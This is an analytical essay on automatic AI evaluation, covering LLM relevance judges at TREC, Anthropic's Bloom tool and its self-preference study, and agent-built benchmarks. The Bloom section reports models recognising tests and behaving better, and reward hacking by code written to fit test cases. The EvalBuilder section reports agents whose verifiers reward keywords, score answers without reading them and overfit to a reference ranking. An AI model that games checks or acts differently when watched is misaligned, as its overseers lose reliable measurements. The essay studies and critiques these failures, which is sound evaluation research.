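The argument proves that no system can beat the answer key, but it doesn't show how soon the limit starts to matter. In the 2025 track, the best run had an nDCG@30 of 0.69 on human judgments and 0.68 on automatic ones, both well below a perfect score of 1. A good system can lose points well before it reaches the limit, as the best systems did in the 2001 experiment, but that experiment used random labels, which are a far worse answer key than a modern model's labels. Stronger evidence would be a system that people rate above the judge model but the judge rates too low. Neither TREC comparison tested for this.

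Human judgments may be nearing their own limit. *Variations in Relevance Judgments* (2025) reports a new round of human judgments on the 2019 TREC Deep Learning collection. As in Voorhees's work, disagreements between the old and new judgments did not affect the ranking of systems. But some models did substantially worse on the new judgments, and others already ranked documents as well as people did. The paper suggests that test collections can expire, because a system may reach the top by fitting one assessor's interpretation of the queries.

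Soboroff allows some exceptions. A model can produce useful judgments if it has more information about relevance than the systems it grades, for instance because its developers trained it on human judgments for the same topics. He also thinks models could help catch assessors' mistakes, and that their judgments may be good enough to use as noisy training data.

### Systems built on the judge's model

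An automatic judge can also be part of a search system. The system fetches candidate passages, uses a language model to grade them, and puts the highest-graded first. This is called reranking. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) does the reverse and tests models built for reranking as judges.

If the system and the evaluation use the same judge, the judge's errors no longer affect all runs alike. For example, the judge that accepts 80% of relevant passages and 20% of irrelevant ones could be used for both, with half the candidates relevant. A system that returns only passages the judge accepts then scores 100%, although only 80% of its results are relevant. A system whose independently chosen results are 90% relevant scores 74% (0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20%), so the worse system wins by 26 points.

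Clarke's team at the University of Waterloo tried this in the 2024 track. They collected the top 20 passages from each of 15 preliminary runs and had GPT-4o, the model behind UMBRELA, grade them with a different prompt, then compare the best ones in pairs to settle their order. The resulting run ranked fifth on UMBRELA's judgments and 28th on the human ones. Noise could explain a difference of a few places, but 23 is a lot, and the team designed the run to produce this kind of gap.

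Reranking with a language model can also bring real improvements. Another of the team's runs reranked the track's baseline with a model, which moved it from ninth place to fourth on the human judgments and from seventh to third on UMBRELA's. Developers therefore have good reason to use such models even if they don't intend to cheat.

To see what would happen if everyone did, Clarke and Dietz reranked all the submitted runs using UMBRELA's own grades. This is how well UMBRELA's ranking then agreed with the human one:

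| Runs compared | Tau, original runs | Tau, after reranking with UMBRELA |
|---|---|---|
| Best 60 | about 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Best 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Best 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Best 10 | not reported | 0.38 |
| Best 5 | not reported | −0.40 |

Reranking consistently improved the runs on human judgments, but it inflated their UMBRELA scores far more. UMBRELA scored twelve runs above 0.95, but human judges scored them only 0.68 to 0.72. This also supports Soboroff's argument about a ceiling, because UMBRELA's scores left almost no room for improvement, even though the human scores left plenty.

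The simulation is an extreme case because it used the same grades that were later used to score the runs. A real team would have to produce its own grades, which would differ somewhat. Reranking also makes the runs more alike, so any two judges would find them harder to order. The figure for the best five is especially weak evidence, since a random shuffle of five runs gives a tau of −0.40 or lower about a quarter of the time. The drop from 0.85 to 0.63 among 60 runs is more convincing.

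### The case for automatic judging

Supporters of automatic judging can point out that circularity has limits. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023), an early paper that warned of the problem, suggests that the judge might be too expensive to use in a search system, or might have information that the systems lack. Its researchers doubt the point about cost, because a system could still use the judge on a few documents. They found a tau of 0.86 between GPT-3.5's judgments and human ones on older TREC runs, but still advised against giving up human assessors. Upadhyay's team reached the opposite conclusion in 2024 from an only slightly higher tau.

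The disagreement is partly about what the judgments are for. Upadhyay and colleagues limit their claim to comparing whole runs in evaluations like TREC, and the evidence supports that claim well as long as few systems use the judge. Microsoft's team reported that models judged Bing results more accurately than outside labellers did, and a company that can't afford expert assessors has to compare a model with the alternatives it could use. The organisers of the 2025 track still call automatic judging a reliable substitute at the level of whole runs, though they also collected human judgments.

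Reusing an automatic judge on later systems is riskier. *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* presents its judge as a way to score future systems consistently with an official human leaderboard. But the evidence for that consistency comes from existing runs, and future developers may build their systems around the judge or a similar model.

TREC is now testing automated judges on new search systems. In the Auto-Judge track of its 2026 programme, teams receive the runs submitted to other tracks and predict how they will rank. Predictions were due by 14 October, according to TREC Auto-Judge (2026). TREC's *Call for Participation* says that the organisers will rank the judges by how well they correlate with the official human assessments, once those are available, and analyse where the judges fail. Using current runs avoids a weakness of earlier checks, which often tested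 new judges on old systems. But a correlation over all the runs would again give little weight to the order of the best ones, so the track will need to report agreement on the top runs separately.

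## Bloom: reproducing a finding about models' self-preference

Bloom, a tool that the AI company Anthropic released in December 2025, measures how a model tends to behave, such as whether it flatters users or resists being shut down. The exams and search tests above instead measure how well a system does a job. Three months before Bloom's release, Anthropic reported that, of four Claude models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the least inclined to favour itself when acting as a judge. Bloom's developers used the tool to reproduce this finding.

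Bloom ranked the four models in the same order. The developers' other experiments support Sonnet 4.5's place as the lowest fairly well, but provide almost no support for the order of the other three.

### How Bloom works

A Bloom user starts by writing a configuration file, called the seed, which describes the behaviour to test and sets options such as the length of the conversations and which model does each job. The seed can also include example transcripts. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes the four stages that follow.

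In the understanding stage, a model reads the description and examples and writes a fuller account of the behaviour and why it matters. The later stages reuse this account, partly so that the models running them don't refuse to deal with misbehaviour. In the ideation stage, a model invents scenarios, each with a situation, a simulated user and standing instructions for the target (the model under test). In the rollout stage, a model plays the user and makes up the results of any tools the target calls. The conversation ends when it reaches the turn limit or the behaviour appears.

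In the judgment stage, an LLM judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the target showed the behaviour. Bloom's main result is the elicitation rate, the share of transcripts that score 7 or more. A meta-judge then writes a report on the whole set of tests, covering which scenarios brought out the behaviour and what the results suggest about the target. It works from the first judge's scores and summaries, so that judge's mistakes carry over into the report.

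Bloom normally writes new scenarios on every run, so two runs with the same seed test the same topic with different scenarios. Gupta and colleagues advise users to publish the seed with any result.

### The original finding

A system card is a report on a model's abilities and safety that a developer publishes with the model. For Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) on Claude Sonnet 4.5, researchers measured self-preference with two tasks. One asked a model to pick the best AI model from a set of benchmark scores, and the other asked it to pick its favourite poem from several by different AI models. The researchers varied which poem they credited to which model. They also ran control versions with code names, so that the model couldn't tell which option was its own. The bias was the difference between the two:

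bias = P(chooses itself, real names) − P(chooses itself, code names)

A positive value means that the model favours itself, and a negative one means that it marks itself down.

On the poems, all four models favoured themselves, Sonnet 4.5 the least. On the benchmark scores, Sonnet 4.5 favoured itself slightly and Claude Sonnet 4 much more, while Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were biased against themselves. Sonnet 4.5 was therefore the least inclined to favour itself only on the poems. Gupta and colleagues summarise these results by saying that the system card identifies Sonnet 4.5 as the least biased.

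When scores fall below zero, "least biased" can mean either most neutral or lowest in self-preference. A judge with a bias of −20 points is less neutral than one with a bias of +5, but it has lower self-preference. When Anthropic later repeated both tasks for the system card of Claude Opus 4.5, that model showed less self-preference than other recent Claude models on each task, but on the benchmark scores it was also more biased against itself than recent models had been.

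### How closely the new test copied the old one

Gupta and colleagues gave Bloom four example transcripts in the system card's format, which shows the target several items, marks one as the target's own, and asks it to pick the best. They took the definition of self-preference in Bloom's published benchmark almost word for word from the system card. For each of the four Claude models, Bloom then produced three sets of 50 tests, using items such as poems, code snippets and interviews.

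The two studies differed in these ways:

| | System card | Bloom |
|---|---|---|
| Items to choose from | Benchmark scores or poems | Poems, code, interviews and similar items |
| Control with code names | Yes | No |
| Control for the order of the options | Many permutations of each prompt | None |
| Measure | Change in the chance of choosing itself | Share of transcripts in which it favoured itself |

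Because the studies measure bias differently, only their rankings of the models can be compared, and even the rankings could differ if both studies are sound. Suppose model A picks its own poem 50% of the time under code names and 60% under real names, while model B goes from 20% to 45%. The system card measures bias as the increase, so A is less biased, at 10 points against B's 25. But A looks more biased by a simple count of self-choices under real names, at 60% against 45%.

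Bloom partly avoids this problem because it can write options of about equal quality, so all the models should pick their own option at about the same rate when names are removed. But Gupta and colleagues didn't check this with a control, and they counted any choice of the target's own option as bias, whatever reason the target gave. They also didn't control the order of the options, reasoning that its effect should be equal across experiments. That would be true only if order affected all four models equally. If Sonnet 4 is more likely than the other models to pick the first option, and its own option often comes first, the effect of order will look like self-preference.

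A random ranking of four models would be right 1 time in 24, but that figure makes Bloom's result look more impressive than it is. Sonnet 4.5 was the newest of the four, and Anthropic had reported that it behaved better than earlier Claude models on many safety measures, so someone could have guessed without a test that it would be the least biased. With its place fixed, a random ranking of the other three would be right 1 time in 6.

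By Campbell and Fiske's standard, this is mostly a check of reliability, because the new test took its definition and format from the old one. It shows that software can turn four examples into 150 varied tests without losing the original result. This is useful for writing new questions for an existing test, but it is weaker evidence that Bloom would have reached the same conclusion on its own.

The number of tests also limits how finely Bloom can rank models. If a model's true rate is near 50%, the rate measured over 150 independent tests has a standard error of about 4 points. Two models would need to be about 11 points apart for the difference to be clear.

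### Two other reasons for a low score

Even if both studies ranked the models correctly, their explanations for why Sonnet 4.5 came lowest might differ. In a separate experiment, Gupta and colleagues let Sonnet 4 reason for longer before answering, and its self-preference fell, most sharply between medium and high effort. This happened because it more often noticed the conflict of interest and declined to judge its own work, not because it chose the other options more evenly.

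Declining may be the right thing to do, but it makes the elicitation rate harder to interpret. A model that picks at random from three options chooses itself 33% of the time. A model that declines in 80 cases out of 100 and chooses itself in the other 20 has a rate of only 20%, although it favours itself whenever it chooses. A company that wants a neutral judge would need to know how often a model declines and what it chooses when it doesn't.

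A model may also behave better because it recognises a test. Gupta and colleagues tested 16 models on several behaviours, and Sonnet 4.5 was one of only four that repeatedly showed signs of recognising the tests. In two-turn tests of self-preference, it favoured itself less in transcripts where those signs were stronger. Removing the transcripts that looked unrealistic, invalid or recognisable as tests raised its rate of self-preference slightly.

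The slight rise suggests that the model's stated awareness of being tested doesn't explain much of the result. Filtering can't remove cases where the model recognises a test without saying so, a possibility Anthropic raised in the system card. The original tasks were also artificial, so unstated awareness could have lowered Sonnet 4.5's score in both studies, and their results would still agree.

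### Does the ranking survive a change of settings?

Gupta and colleagues re-ran the comparison with different numbers of example transcripts, conversation lengths and levels of reasoning effort for the evaluator, the model that writes and runs the tests. They measured how well the resulting rankings agreed with Kendall's W. Let m be the number of settings, n the number of models, Rᵢ the sum of model i's ranks across the settings, and R̄ the average of those sums. Then

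W = 12 Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² / (m²(n³ − n))

W is 1 if every setting gives the same order and 0 if all the models have equal rank sums. It is related to the average Spearman's rho between pairs of settings:

average ρ = (mW − 1) / (m − 1)

The first three columns below come from the published results, and the other two follow from the formulas.

| Setting varied | Number of settings | W | Average rho between two settings | Expected W if only Sonnet 4.5's place is fixed |
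|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example transcripts (0 to 4) | 5 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Conversation length (1, 2, 5 or 10 turns) | 4 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Evaluator's reasoning effort | 4 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.70 |

Gupta and colleagues call the rankings mostly robust to the first two changes and more sensitive to the third. But an average rho of 0.5 to 0.6 is modest, and Sonnet 4.5 alone could account for it.

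To see why, we can give rank 1 to the model with the least self-preference. If Sonnet 4.5 has rank 1 in all four settings, its rank sum is 4. W is then lowest when the other three models each have a rank sum of 12. The average sum is 10, so the squared differences add up to 36 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 48, and W = 12 × 48 / (16 × 60) = 0.6. If the other three models are ranked at random in every setting, W will average 0.70 with four settings and 0.68 with five.

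All three published values are below these averages, so they give no sign that Sonnet 4, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 have a stable order. With so few settings, a weak but real order could go unnoticed, and models with similar rates will often swap places by chance. But Anthropic presented the exact match with the system card as the main result, and that match came from one configuration. A different level of evaluator effort could easily have produced another order. Ideally, evaluator effort wouldn't affect the ranking, because it is unrelated to the target's self-preference.

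The evidence for Sonnet 4.5 is better. Gupta and colleagues report that it ranked lowest for bias in nearly all configurations. Anthropic's announcement of Bloom went further, saying that Sonnet 4.5 showed the least bias "regardless of how these options are configured". That can't be true at all four levels of evaluator effort, because W was 0.38 and would have been at least 0.6 if Sonnet 4.5 had been the sole lowest model at each level.

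The amount of self-preference Bloom found also depended on the settings. Adding one example transcript raised the rates, while further examples made less difference. Without examples, the evaluator's tests departed from the system card's format. In one, the target had to rank three anonymous research abstracts, one of which described a training method like Claude's. Gupta and colleagues consider this a valid alternative, but the target can only show self-preference if it recognises that the abstract relates to itself. A low score could mean that the target is impartial or that it didn't recognise the connection.

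Longer conversations tended to lower the rates, because the target had a chance to withdraw a biased first answer.

### Testing Bloom on deliberately altered models

Gupta and colleagues point out that the true rate of a behaviour is generally unknown, and that comparing Bloom's scores directly with an existing benchmark is unreliable because the scenarios differ and models can react to small changes in wording. So besides using the system card, they created models whose behaviour they had good reason to expect. This is a known-groups check, like the one Cronbach and Meehl described with churchgoers and non-churchgoers.

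The test used ten quirks, such as flattering users or defending inanimate objects. For each quirk, Bloom compared a Claude model instructed by a system prompt to behave that way with the same model without the prompt. The judge did not see the prompt. Each comparison used three sets of 50 conversations per model, both with and without example transcripts.

Bloom separated the altered model from the original for nine of the ten quirks, and examples made no noticeable difference. In the results Anthropic published with its announcement, the model told to defend objects did so in about 70% of conversations, and the original did in almost none. The rates for writing code that fits the given test cases without solving the problem were about 86% and 39%.

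The exception was self-promotion. With example transcripts, the original model had a self-promotion rate of about 65% and the altered one about 57%. Gupta and colleagues read the transcripts and concluded that the original model did promote itself about as much as the altered one. If so, Bloom's finding of no gap was correct, and the assumption that the two models differed was wrong. This explanation is plausible, but they looked for it only after seeing the result, and a judge that flags self-promotion too readily could also give both models high scores.

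This exception matters for the case study because self-promotion is the quirk most like self-preference. None of the ten altered models was told to favour its own work when judging, so the check's success on other behaviours doesn't directly support the ranking of the four Claude models.

The check was also easier than ranking ordinary models. The researchers used the same description of each quirk to instruct the altered model and to specify the behaviour Bloom should test for. A model that follows the instruction will probably show that behaviour clearly and in the form described. A test that can distinguish 70% from almost zero may still be unable to rank two models at 50% and 55%. A harder check would use models with the same quirk at several known strengths, as Saad-Falcon and colleagues did with their artificial question-answering systems.

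The altered models also showed that Bloom's written reports can state a cause for a behavior without evidence. The meta-judge correctly described the flattering model as highly prone to flattery, but called this "a fundamental aspect of the model's behavior rather than context-dependent responses". A system prompt had told the model to flatter, and the judges couldn't see that prompt.

### Whether people agree with the judge

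Every elicitation rate depends on the judge's scores. To check how reliable these are, Gupta and colleagues hand-scored 40 transcripts covering 12 behaviours and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1, their usual judge, had a Spearman correlation of 0.86 with the human scores. With 40 transcripts, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.74 to 0.92. The correlation was 0.75 for Sonnet 4.5, 0.47 for GPT-5 and 0.23 for OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B.

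These figures don't show that Claude models are better judges in general. The developers refined the judge's instructions by studying the mistakes of Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, so other models might do better with instructions written for them. The transcripts also ranged from clear failures to harmless conversations, which raises the correlation.

A rank correlation would also be unaffected if a judge scored every transcript two points too high, even though transcripts that deserved a 5 or 6 would then reach the threshold of 7 and count as cases of the behaviour. Gupta and colleagues addressed this by sorting the scores into low (1 to 3), medium (4 to 6) and high (7 to 10). Opus 4.1 agreed with people most consistently in the low and high groups, and the few large disagreements showed no pattern. This is more reassuring than the correlation because the measure depends on which scores reach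 7.

They also had judges score the same 50 transcripts five times. Claude Sonnet 4 almost never changed its scores, while GPT-5 often did.

Opus 4.1 was also one of the four models it ranked in the case study, so it might have excused its own self-preference. It had little room to do so, because any choice of the target's own option counted as bias. There is also some reassuring evidence from outside Anthropic. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) used the later Claude Opus 4.5 to judge 24 models and found negligible favouritism towards Claude models.

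Petrova and Burden, of the research company Prolific, also checked whether people and the judge gave the same reasons for their scores. On 50 scenarios, each rated by five people, the judge's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.75 with the human ones. But when people and the judge marked which specific failures had occurred, their agreement was only 0.11 on the F1 scale, which runs from 0 to 1, compared with 0.69 for good behaviours. Petrova and Burden note that unclear criteria may be part of the reason. A report based on such a judge could still give about the right score but attribute it to the wrong behaviour.

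### Changing the models that write and run the tests

Majurski and Matuszek found that changing the generator in a question-writing pipeline could remove much of the pipeline's agreement with human tests. Gupta and colleagues looked for similar effects in two of Bloom's stages.

Four models first wrote 100 questions each to test for political bias. Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4 mostly asked for opinions, while GPT-5 and Kimi K2 mostly asked about policy. Grok 4 wrote the most questions with a Democratic slant, and GPT-5's were almost all neutral. Letting the question-writing model search the web also made its questions mostly neutral. This experiment compared only the questions, so it doesn't show how much the tested models' scores would change. Still, two reports on "political bias" could use quite different questions without their authors intending it.

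The test of the rollout stage kept the scenarios and judge fixed and changed only the model that talked to the target. This sometimes made a large difference to the scores. One altered model was supposed to become more energetic as a conversation went on. With most of the models that talked to it, its average score was about 6 points above the original model's, but with GPT-5 the difference was only 1 point. A developer who had started with GPT-5 might have concluded that Bloom could barely detect this quirk.

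Skapars and Manino (2026) found smaller effects in *BLOOM-WILT*. They compared Gemma 4 26B, which they could run themselves, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Bloom's evaluator role and found the two interchangeable for their purposes. The two models' judge scores also agreed closely. The number of attempts changed their results much more. When Bloom tested whether the small model Qwen3.5 4B would encourage self-harm, its average score, converted to a percentage, was 23.5% with one conversation per scenario and 51.0% when they ran several and kept one of the worst. The first figure is closer to what a user would typically see and the second is closer to the model's worst behavior, so a report has to state which it gives.

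Petri, Anthropic's related tool for exploring a model's behaviour, can be just as sensitive. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) gave Petri's auditor, the counterpart of Bloom's evaluator, transcripts of the target model attempting a similar existing benchmark. Scores for reward hacking (cheating on a task instead of solving it) rose for all four pairs of auditor and target, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1 on a ten-point scale. Giving the auditor only the benchmark's abstract produced most of the increase. Giving it a real codebase as inspiration lowered the scores for two pairs, in one case from 4.8 to 1.3.

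They found no consistent effect for sycophancy or compliance with harmful requests, and the increase from transcripts disappeared when they described reward hacking differently. These results come from another tool, but are a reason for caution about Bloom's case study, which also gave the evaluator material modelled on the test it was meant to reproduce.

### Use outside Anthropic

Anthropic trained the four models, wrote the reference study and built Bloom. The developers knew the expected ranking when they set up the test, and Bloom users normally adjust the settings until sample tests capture what they intend. Someone who knows the expected ranking can stop adjusting when it appears, even without meaning to, though there is no evidence that the developers chose the settings to get a match. Anthropic also has an interest in showing that its newer models behave better. It has released the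 seed files, so an independent group could repeat the comparison, preferably with the settings fixed in advance. No one seems to have done so, and newer models have since replaced all four.

Outside researchers used Bloom in *Story Imprinting* (2026) to test whether AI assistants pick up traits from characters in their training stories. Bloom wrote 12 scenarios in six subject areas, and the researchers compared models trained on the stories with the original model, in 720 conversations per model under each condition. They used GPT-4.1 instead of Claude to run and judge the tests. As a useful safeguard that the self-preference study lacked, they didn't tell GPT-4.1 which behaviour they were looking for while it played the user, so it couldn't deliberately provoke that behaviour.

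*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) uses Bloom's approach to create training data and tests for whether models can predict a judge's score. Its cutoff is above 5, whereas *Story Imprinting* counts scores of 5 or more and Anthropic counts scores of 7 or more, so their rates can't be compared directly, even for the same behaviour.

Petrova and Burden come closest to an outside test of the self-preference results. They wrote their 904 scenarios partly with Bloom's first two stages, had people review the machine-written ones, and used their own software to run and score the tests. On self-preference, one of the 37 behaviours they tested, the 24 models averaged 4.58 out of 5, where 5 is ideal, with little difference between them. In Anthropic's Bloom benchmark, by contrast, Claude Opus 4.5 favoured itself in 43% of tests, and most GPT models did so in 53% to 61%.

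These results don't contradict each other outright, since the scenarios and scoring rules were different. Anthropic counted any choice of the model's own option, which even an impartial model will sometimes make, while Petrova and Burden's judge could give credit for a fair explanation. But one report would leave readers thinking that self-preference was common, and the other that developers had almost solved it.

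Bloom is still in use. The consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) listed it in April as a tool worth assessing, which shows some interest from industry but is not evidence of its accuracy. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* is a newer version built on Petri, with 20 ready-made behaviours. Users choose separate models to write the scenarios, run the conversations and judge them, so they can easily repeat a test with a different model in each role.

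## Agents that build benchmarks, with and without a reference ranking to match

Bloom's developers used a known ranking to check their tool. In EvalBuilder, released in October 2026, matching such a ranking is the whole task. An AI agent receives several models' scores on an expensive benchmark and has 16 hours to build a cheap substitute that ranks the models in the same order.

The agents often came close to matching the reference ranking while they were building their benchmarks, but most of the agreement disappeared when the models answered the final questions again. Other agents build benchmarks with no reference ranking, so their developers have to rely on indirect signs of quality, such as how hard the tasks are and how highly LLM judges rate them.

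### How EvalBuilder works

Zhu and colleagues used two reference benchmarks for programming agents. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real software problems that people screened, and Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 command-line tasks. The most demanding agent benchmarks can take up to a day per task and cost tens of thousands of dollars to run once, so a cheap substitute would be useful.

Of ten recent models, seven are visible to the building agent, which gets their reference scores and the records of their attempts. The other three (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6) are held out. The agent then writes roughly 50 new questions and a verifier, a program that grades each answer from 0 to 1.

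The agent sends its questions to the visible models, grades their answers and runs a fixed evaluator that compares the new scores with the reference scores. The feedback covers rank agreement, the average error in the scores and their spread:

spread = (standard deviation of the new scores) / (standard deviation of the reference scores)

A spread of 1 means the substitute separates the models as widely as the reference does, while at 0.2 the models' scores are five times closer together. The agent looks for pairs of models in the wrong order, questions that every model gets right and grades that look unreliable. It then changes the questions or the verifier and tries again. EvalBuilder saves every round, so the agent can go back to an earlier one if a change makes things worse.

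After the agent submits its benchmark, EvalBuilder sends the final questions to all ten models and grades the new answers, so the agent can't benefit from keeping only the answers that suited the ranking. EvalBuilder also reports pairwise accuracy separately for pairs of visible models and for pairs with at least one held-out model, to show whether the ranking extends to models the agent never tested.

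### Results on fresh answers

Five agents each built one substitute for each reference benchmark. The error is the mean absolute error in percentage points.

| Agent | Reference | Visible pairs right | Pairs with a held-out model right | Rho, all ten models | Error | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Terminal-Bench | 62% | 75% | 0.47 | 20.7 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Terminal-Bench | 67% | 58% | 0.30 | 15.3 | 0.88 |
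| GLM-5.2 | Terminal-Bench | 38% | 58% | 0.04 | 27.7 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.4 | Terminal-Bench | 52% | 42% | −0.06 | 15.8 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Terminal-Bench | 57% | 33% | −0.18 | 33.6 | 0.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | SWE-bench | 50% | 68% | 0.59 | 22.2 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.4 | SWE-bench | 55% | 68% | 0.29 | 7.9 | 0.20 |
| GLM-5.2 | SWE-bench | 55% | 59% | 0.19 | 8.2 | 0.98 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | SWE-bench | 55% | 32% | 0.14 | 3.0 | 0.43 |
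| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | SWE-bench | 70% | 14% | −0.19 | 18.7 | 3.91 |

The last row shows the widest gap. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's substitute for SWE-bench ordered 70% of the visible pairs correctly but only 3 of the 22 pairs with a held-out model. A user who saw only the first figure would have expected the benchmark to be useful for comparing new models.

In five of the ten cases, accuracy was instead higher on the pairs with a held-out model. Each held-out model appears in up to nine pairs, so misplacing one model can change the accuracy on those pairs a lot. Over all ten substitutes, the agents got 56% of the visible pairs right and 51% of the pairs with a held-out model, while guessing would get about half right.

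Zhu and colleagues call the agents' ability promising but limited, and even that may be generous. The highest overall pairwise accuracy was 69%, for Opus 4.7 on Terminal-Bench. A random ranking of ten models would do at least that well about 1 time in 13, and the best of ten random rankings would do so more often than not. Opus's rho of 0.59 on SWE-bench is slightly less likely by chance, at roughly 1 time in 25.

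Some of the disagreement may come from the reference benchmarks. Terminal-Bench has 89 tasks, so a score near 70% has a standard error of about 5 points, and a second run might also reorder closely matched models.

A small score error doesn't mean that a benchmark ranks models correctly. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's substitute for SWE-bench had the smallest error, 3 points, but put most pairs of models in the wrong order. The ten models have similar scores on SWE-bench, so a test that gave every model the average score would also have a small error, even though it couldn't rank them.

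### What happened to the agreement

The largest losses came before any held-out model was involved. For five of the ten runs, the construction records show how well the agent's benchmark ranked the visible models before the fresh answers came in:

| Agent and reference | Visible pairs, during construction | Visible pairs, fresh answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, SWE-bench | 90% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Terminal-Bench | 90% | 67% |
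| Claude Opus 4.7, SWE-bench | 80% | 50% |
| GLM-5.2, SWE-bench | 75% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Terminal-Bench | 29% | 57% |

These are the same models, so the first four drops can't come from a failure to generalise to new models. The agents had partly fitted their benchmarks to accidents in one set of answers. The last row also fits this explanation, because that agent never matched the ranking and its accuracy rose towards 50% with new answers.

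DeepSeek-V4-Flash's work on SWE-bench shows how this can happen. Most of the agent's first questions were too easy to separate the models. It then wrote a larger pool and picked the nine questions whose scores best fitted the reference ranking. EvalBuilder requires at least 40 questions, so the agent added 31 on which all the visible models scored the same. The resulting benchmark had a rho of 0.97, but only nine of its 40 questions affected the ranking. The agent noted this weakness in its records but kept the benchmark because broader sets of questions agreed less well with the reference.

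GPT-5.4's SWE-bench verifier scored answers on surface features. It looked for keywords and signs of code, and the agent adjusted the penalties for long answers until the ranking improved. Zhu and colleagues tested the verifier with non-answers made of the right keywords, some padding and a function that did nothing, and these still scored highly. They also found that, during this run, the held-out model Kimi K2.6 had been answering under the name of a visible model, Kimi K2.5, so the agent had in effect already tested it.

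In GPT-5.4's Terminal-Bench substitute, the verifier had grading rules for only six questions. On the rest, it gave every non-empty answer 0.1, right or wrong. This explains why the spread was only 0.06.

Opus 4.7's results may look better than they should. Its SWE-bench verifier stored penalties for particular visible models and applied them again to those models' new answers without reading the answers. The held-out models had no stored penalties. If the held-out models are stronger than most of the visible ones, as Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 probably are, the lack of penalties would have put many pairs in the right order. The verifier gave all three held-out models the same score, so it couldn't rank them against each other.

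### Why a fitted match is weaker evidence

Matching a reference ranking is good evidence for a benchmark if a bad benchmark would seldom do it. Suppose there are seven models, and a match means ordering at least 17 of the 21 pairs correctly. A bad benchmark that ranks the models at random would match about 3.5% of the time. If a good benchmark would match 80% of the time, a match is about 23 times as likely from a good benchmark as from a bad one.

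Now suppose an agent tries 20 versions and submits the one that matches best. Even if all 20 are random, the chance that at least one gets 17 pairs right is

1 − (1 − 0.035)²⁰ ≈ 0.51

A good benchmark would now match the reference ranking almost every time, but so would a bad one half the time. A match is only about twice as likely from a good benchmark as from a bad one, so it should change a reader's mind very little.

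Real revisions aren't random, because an agent may be fixing a wrong answer key or a faulty test. Opus 4.7 did both. Other changes are more like the example. GLM-5.2 tried seven ways of weighting three kinds of score and kept one that got 75% of the visible pairs right, while four others got 70%. The reference separates 20 pairs, so the difference was a single pair.

Fitting a benchmark to known scores can still work if the developers test it on models they left out. *PACE* (2026) selects 100 existing questions and fits a statistical model to predict agent benchmark scores from them. The developers left out each model in turn and predicted its score from the others. The predictions put an average of 84% of model pairs in the right order across four agent benchmarks, including 79% on SWE-bench Verified. The comparison with EvalBuilder is rough because the two studies tested different models,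 but there is no sign yet that having agents write new questions works better than carefully selecting old ones.

### Science tasks that judges prefer to human ones

*AutoSciBench* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is designed to write harder tests for AI agents that analyse scientific data. It has no reference ranking to match. Researchers from the biotechnology company Genentech and the Korean university KAIST used it to create tasks in computational biology, materials science and clinical imaging.

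A generator model first decides what kind of data and analysis a task should involve, using existing benchmarks and scientific papers as examples. It then plans the task and produces a question, data files and an answer key. The same model attempts the task three times, and a judge reviews the attempts. If any attempt succeeds, or the answer is ambiguous, the generator revises the task, for up to ten rounds. Lessons from earlier tasks also guide the choice of later ones.

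In one example, an agent had to count the original molecules in a DNA sample, each of which carried a short barcode. Counting the different barcodes gave the right answer at first. The generator then added realistic sequencing errors, which created extra barcodes, and the agent counted too many molecules in all three attempts.

Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol each generated 50 tasks per field. The same two models then rated these and the human-made tasks from 1 to 5 for verifiability (a clear answer that someone can check), scientific usefulness and suitability for testing agents. These are the averages over both judges and all three criteria:

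| Source of the tasks | Computational biology | Materials science | Clinical imaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-made benchmark | 3.18 | 2.54 | 2.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.93 | 3.87 | 3.07 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.28 | 4.06 | 4.02 |

The two judges also agreed fairly well on individual tasks. Across all the tasks, the rank correlation between their ratings was 0.74 for verifiability, 0.84 for usefulness and 0.87 for suitability.

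Opus 4.8 rated GPT-5.6 Sol's tasks above its own in all three fields, so simple self-preference doesn't explain the scores. But both judges also generated tasks, so they may share a bias toward machine-written ones, and high agreement between them can't rule that out. Ratings from scientists would be a better test.

The criteria may also have favoured the generated tasks. One criterion was suitability for testing agents, and AutoSciBench sets out to produce tasks suited to that. In materials science, the human tasks scored only 1.39 for suitability but 4.76 for verifiability, well above the generated tasks (3.49 and 3.93). Verifiability was the only criterion on which the human tasks did better, and a report that gave only the average would hide this.

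The judges rated the questions and data files without the answer keys, so the ratings don't show whether the keys were right. But GPT-6 Astra got 96% on GPT-5.6 Sol's tasks in both biology and materials science, so few of those keys can be wrong unless Astra makes the same mistakes. Astra got 81% on Opus 4.8's biology tasks, the highest score of any model, so more of those keys could be wrong.

### Do the generated science tests rank models alike?

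Kim and colleagues report that average accuracy was 22.4 points lower on Opus 4.8's biology tasks than on the human ones, and 25.5 points lower in materials science. They don't calculate rank agreement, but they give the scores of ten models, from which anyone can. The human biology benchmark is the best available reference because its scores range from 34% to 98%:

| Generated test | Generator | Rho with the human biology ranking |
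|---|---|---|
| Computational biology | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.76 |
| Computational biology | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.76 |
| Materials science | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.72 |
| Materials science | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.76 |
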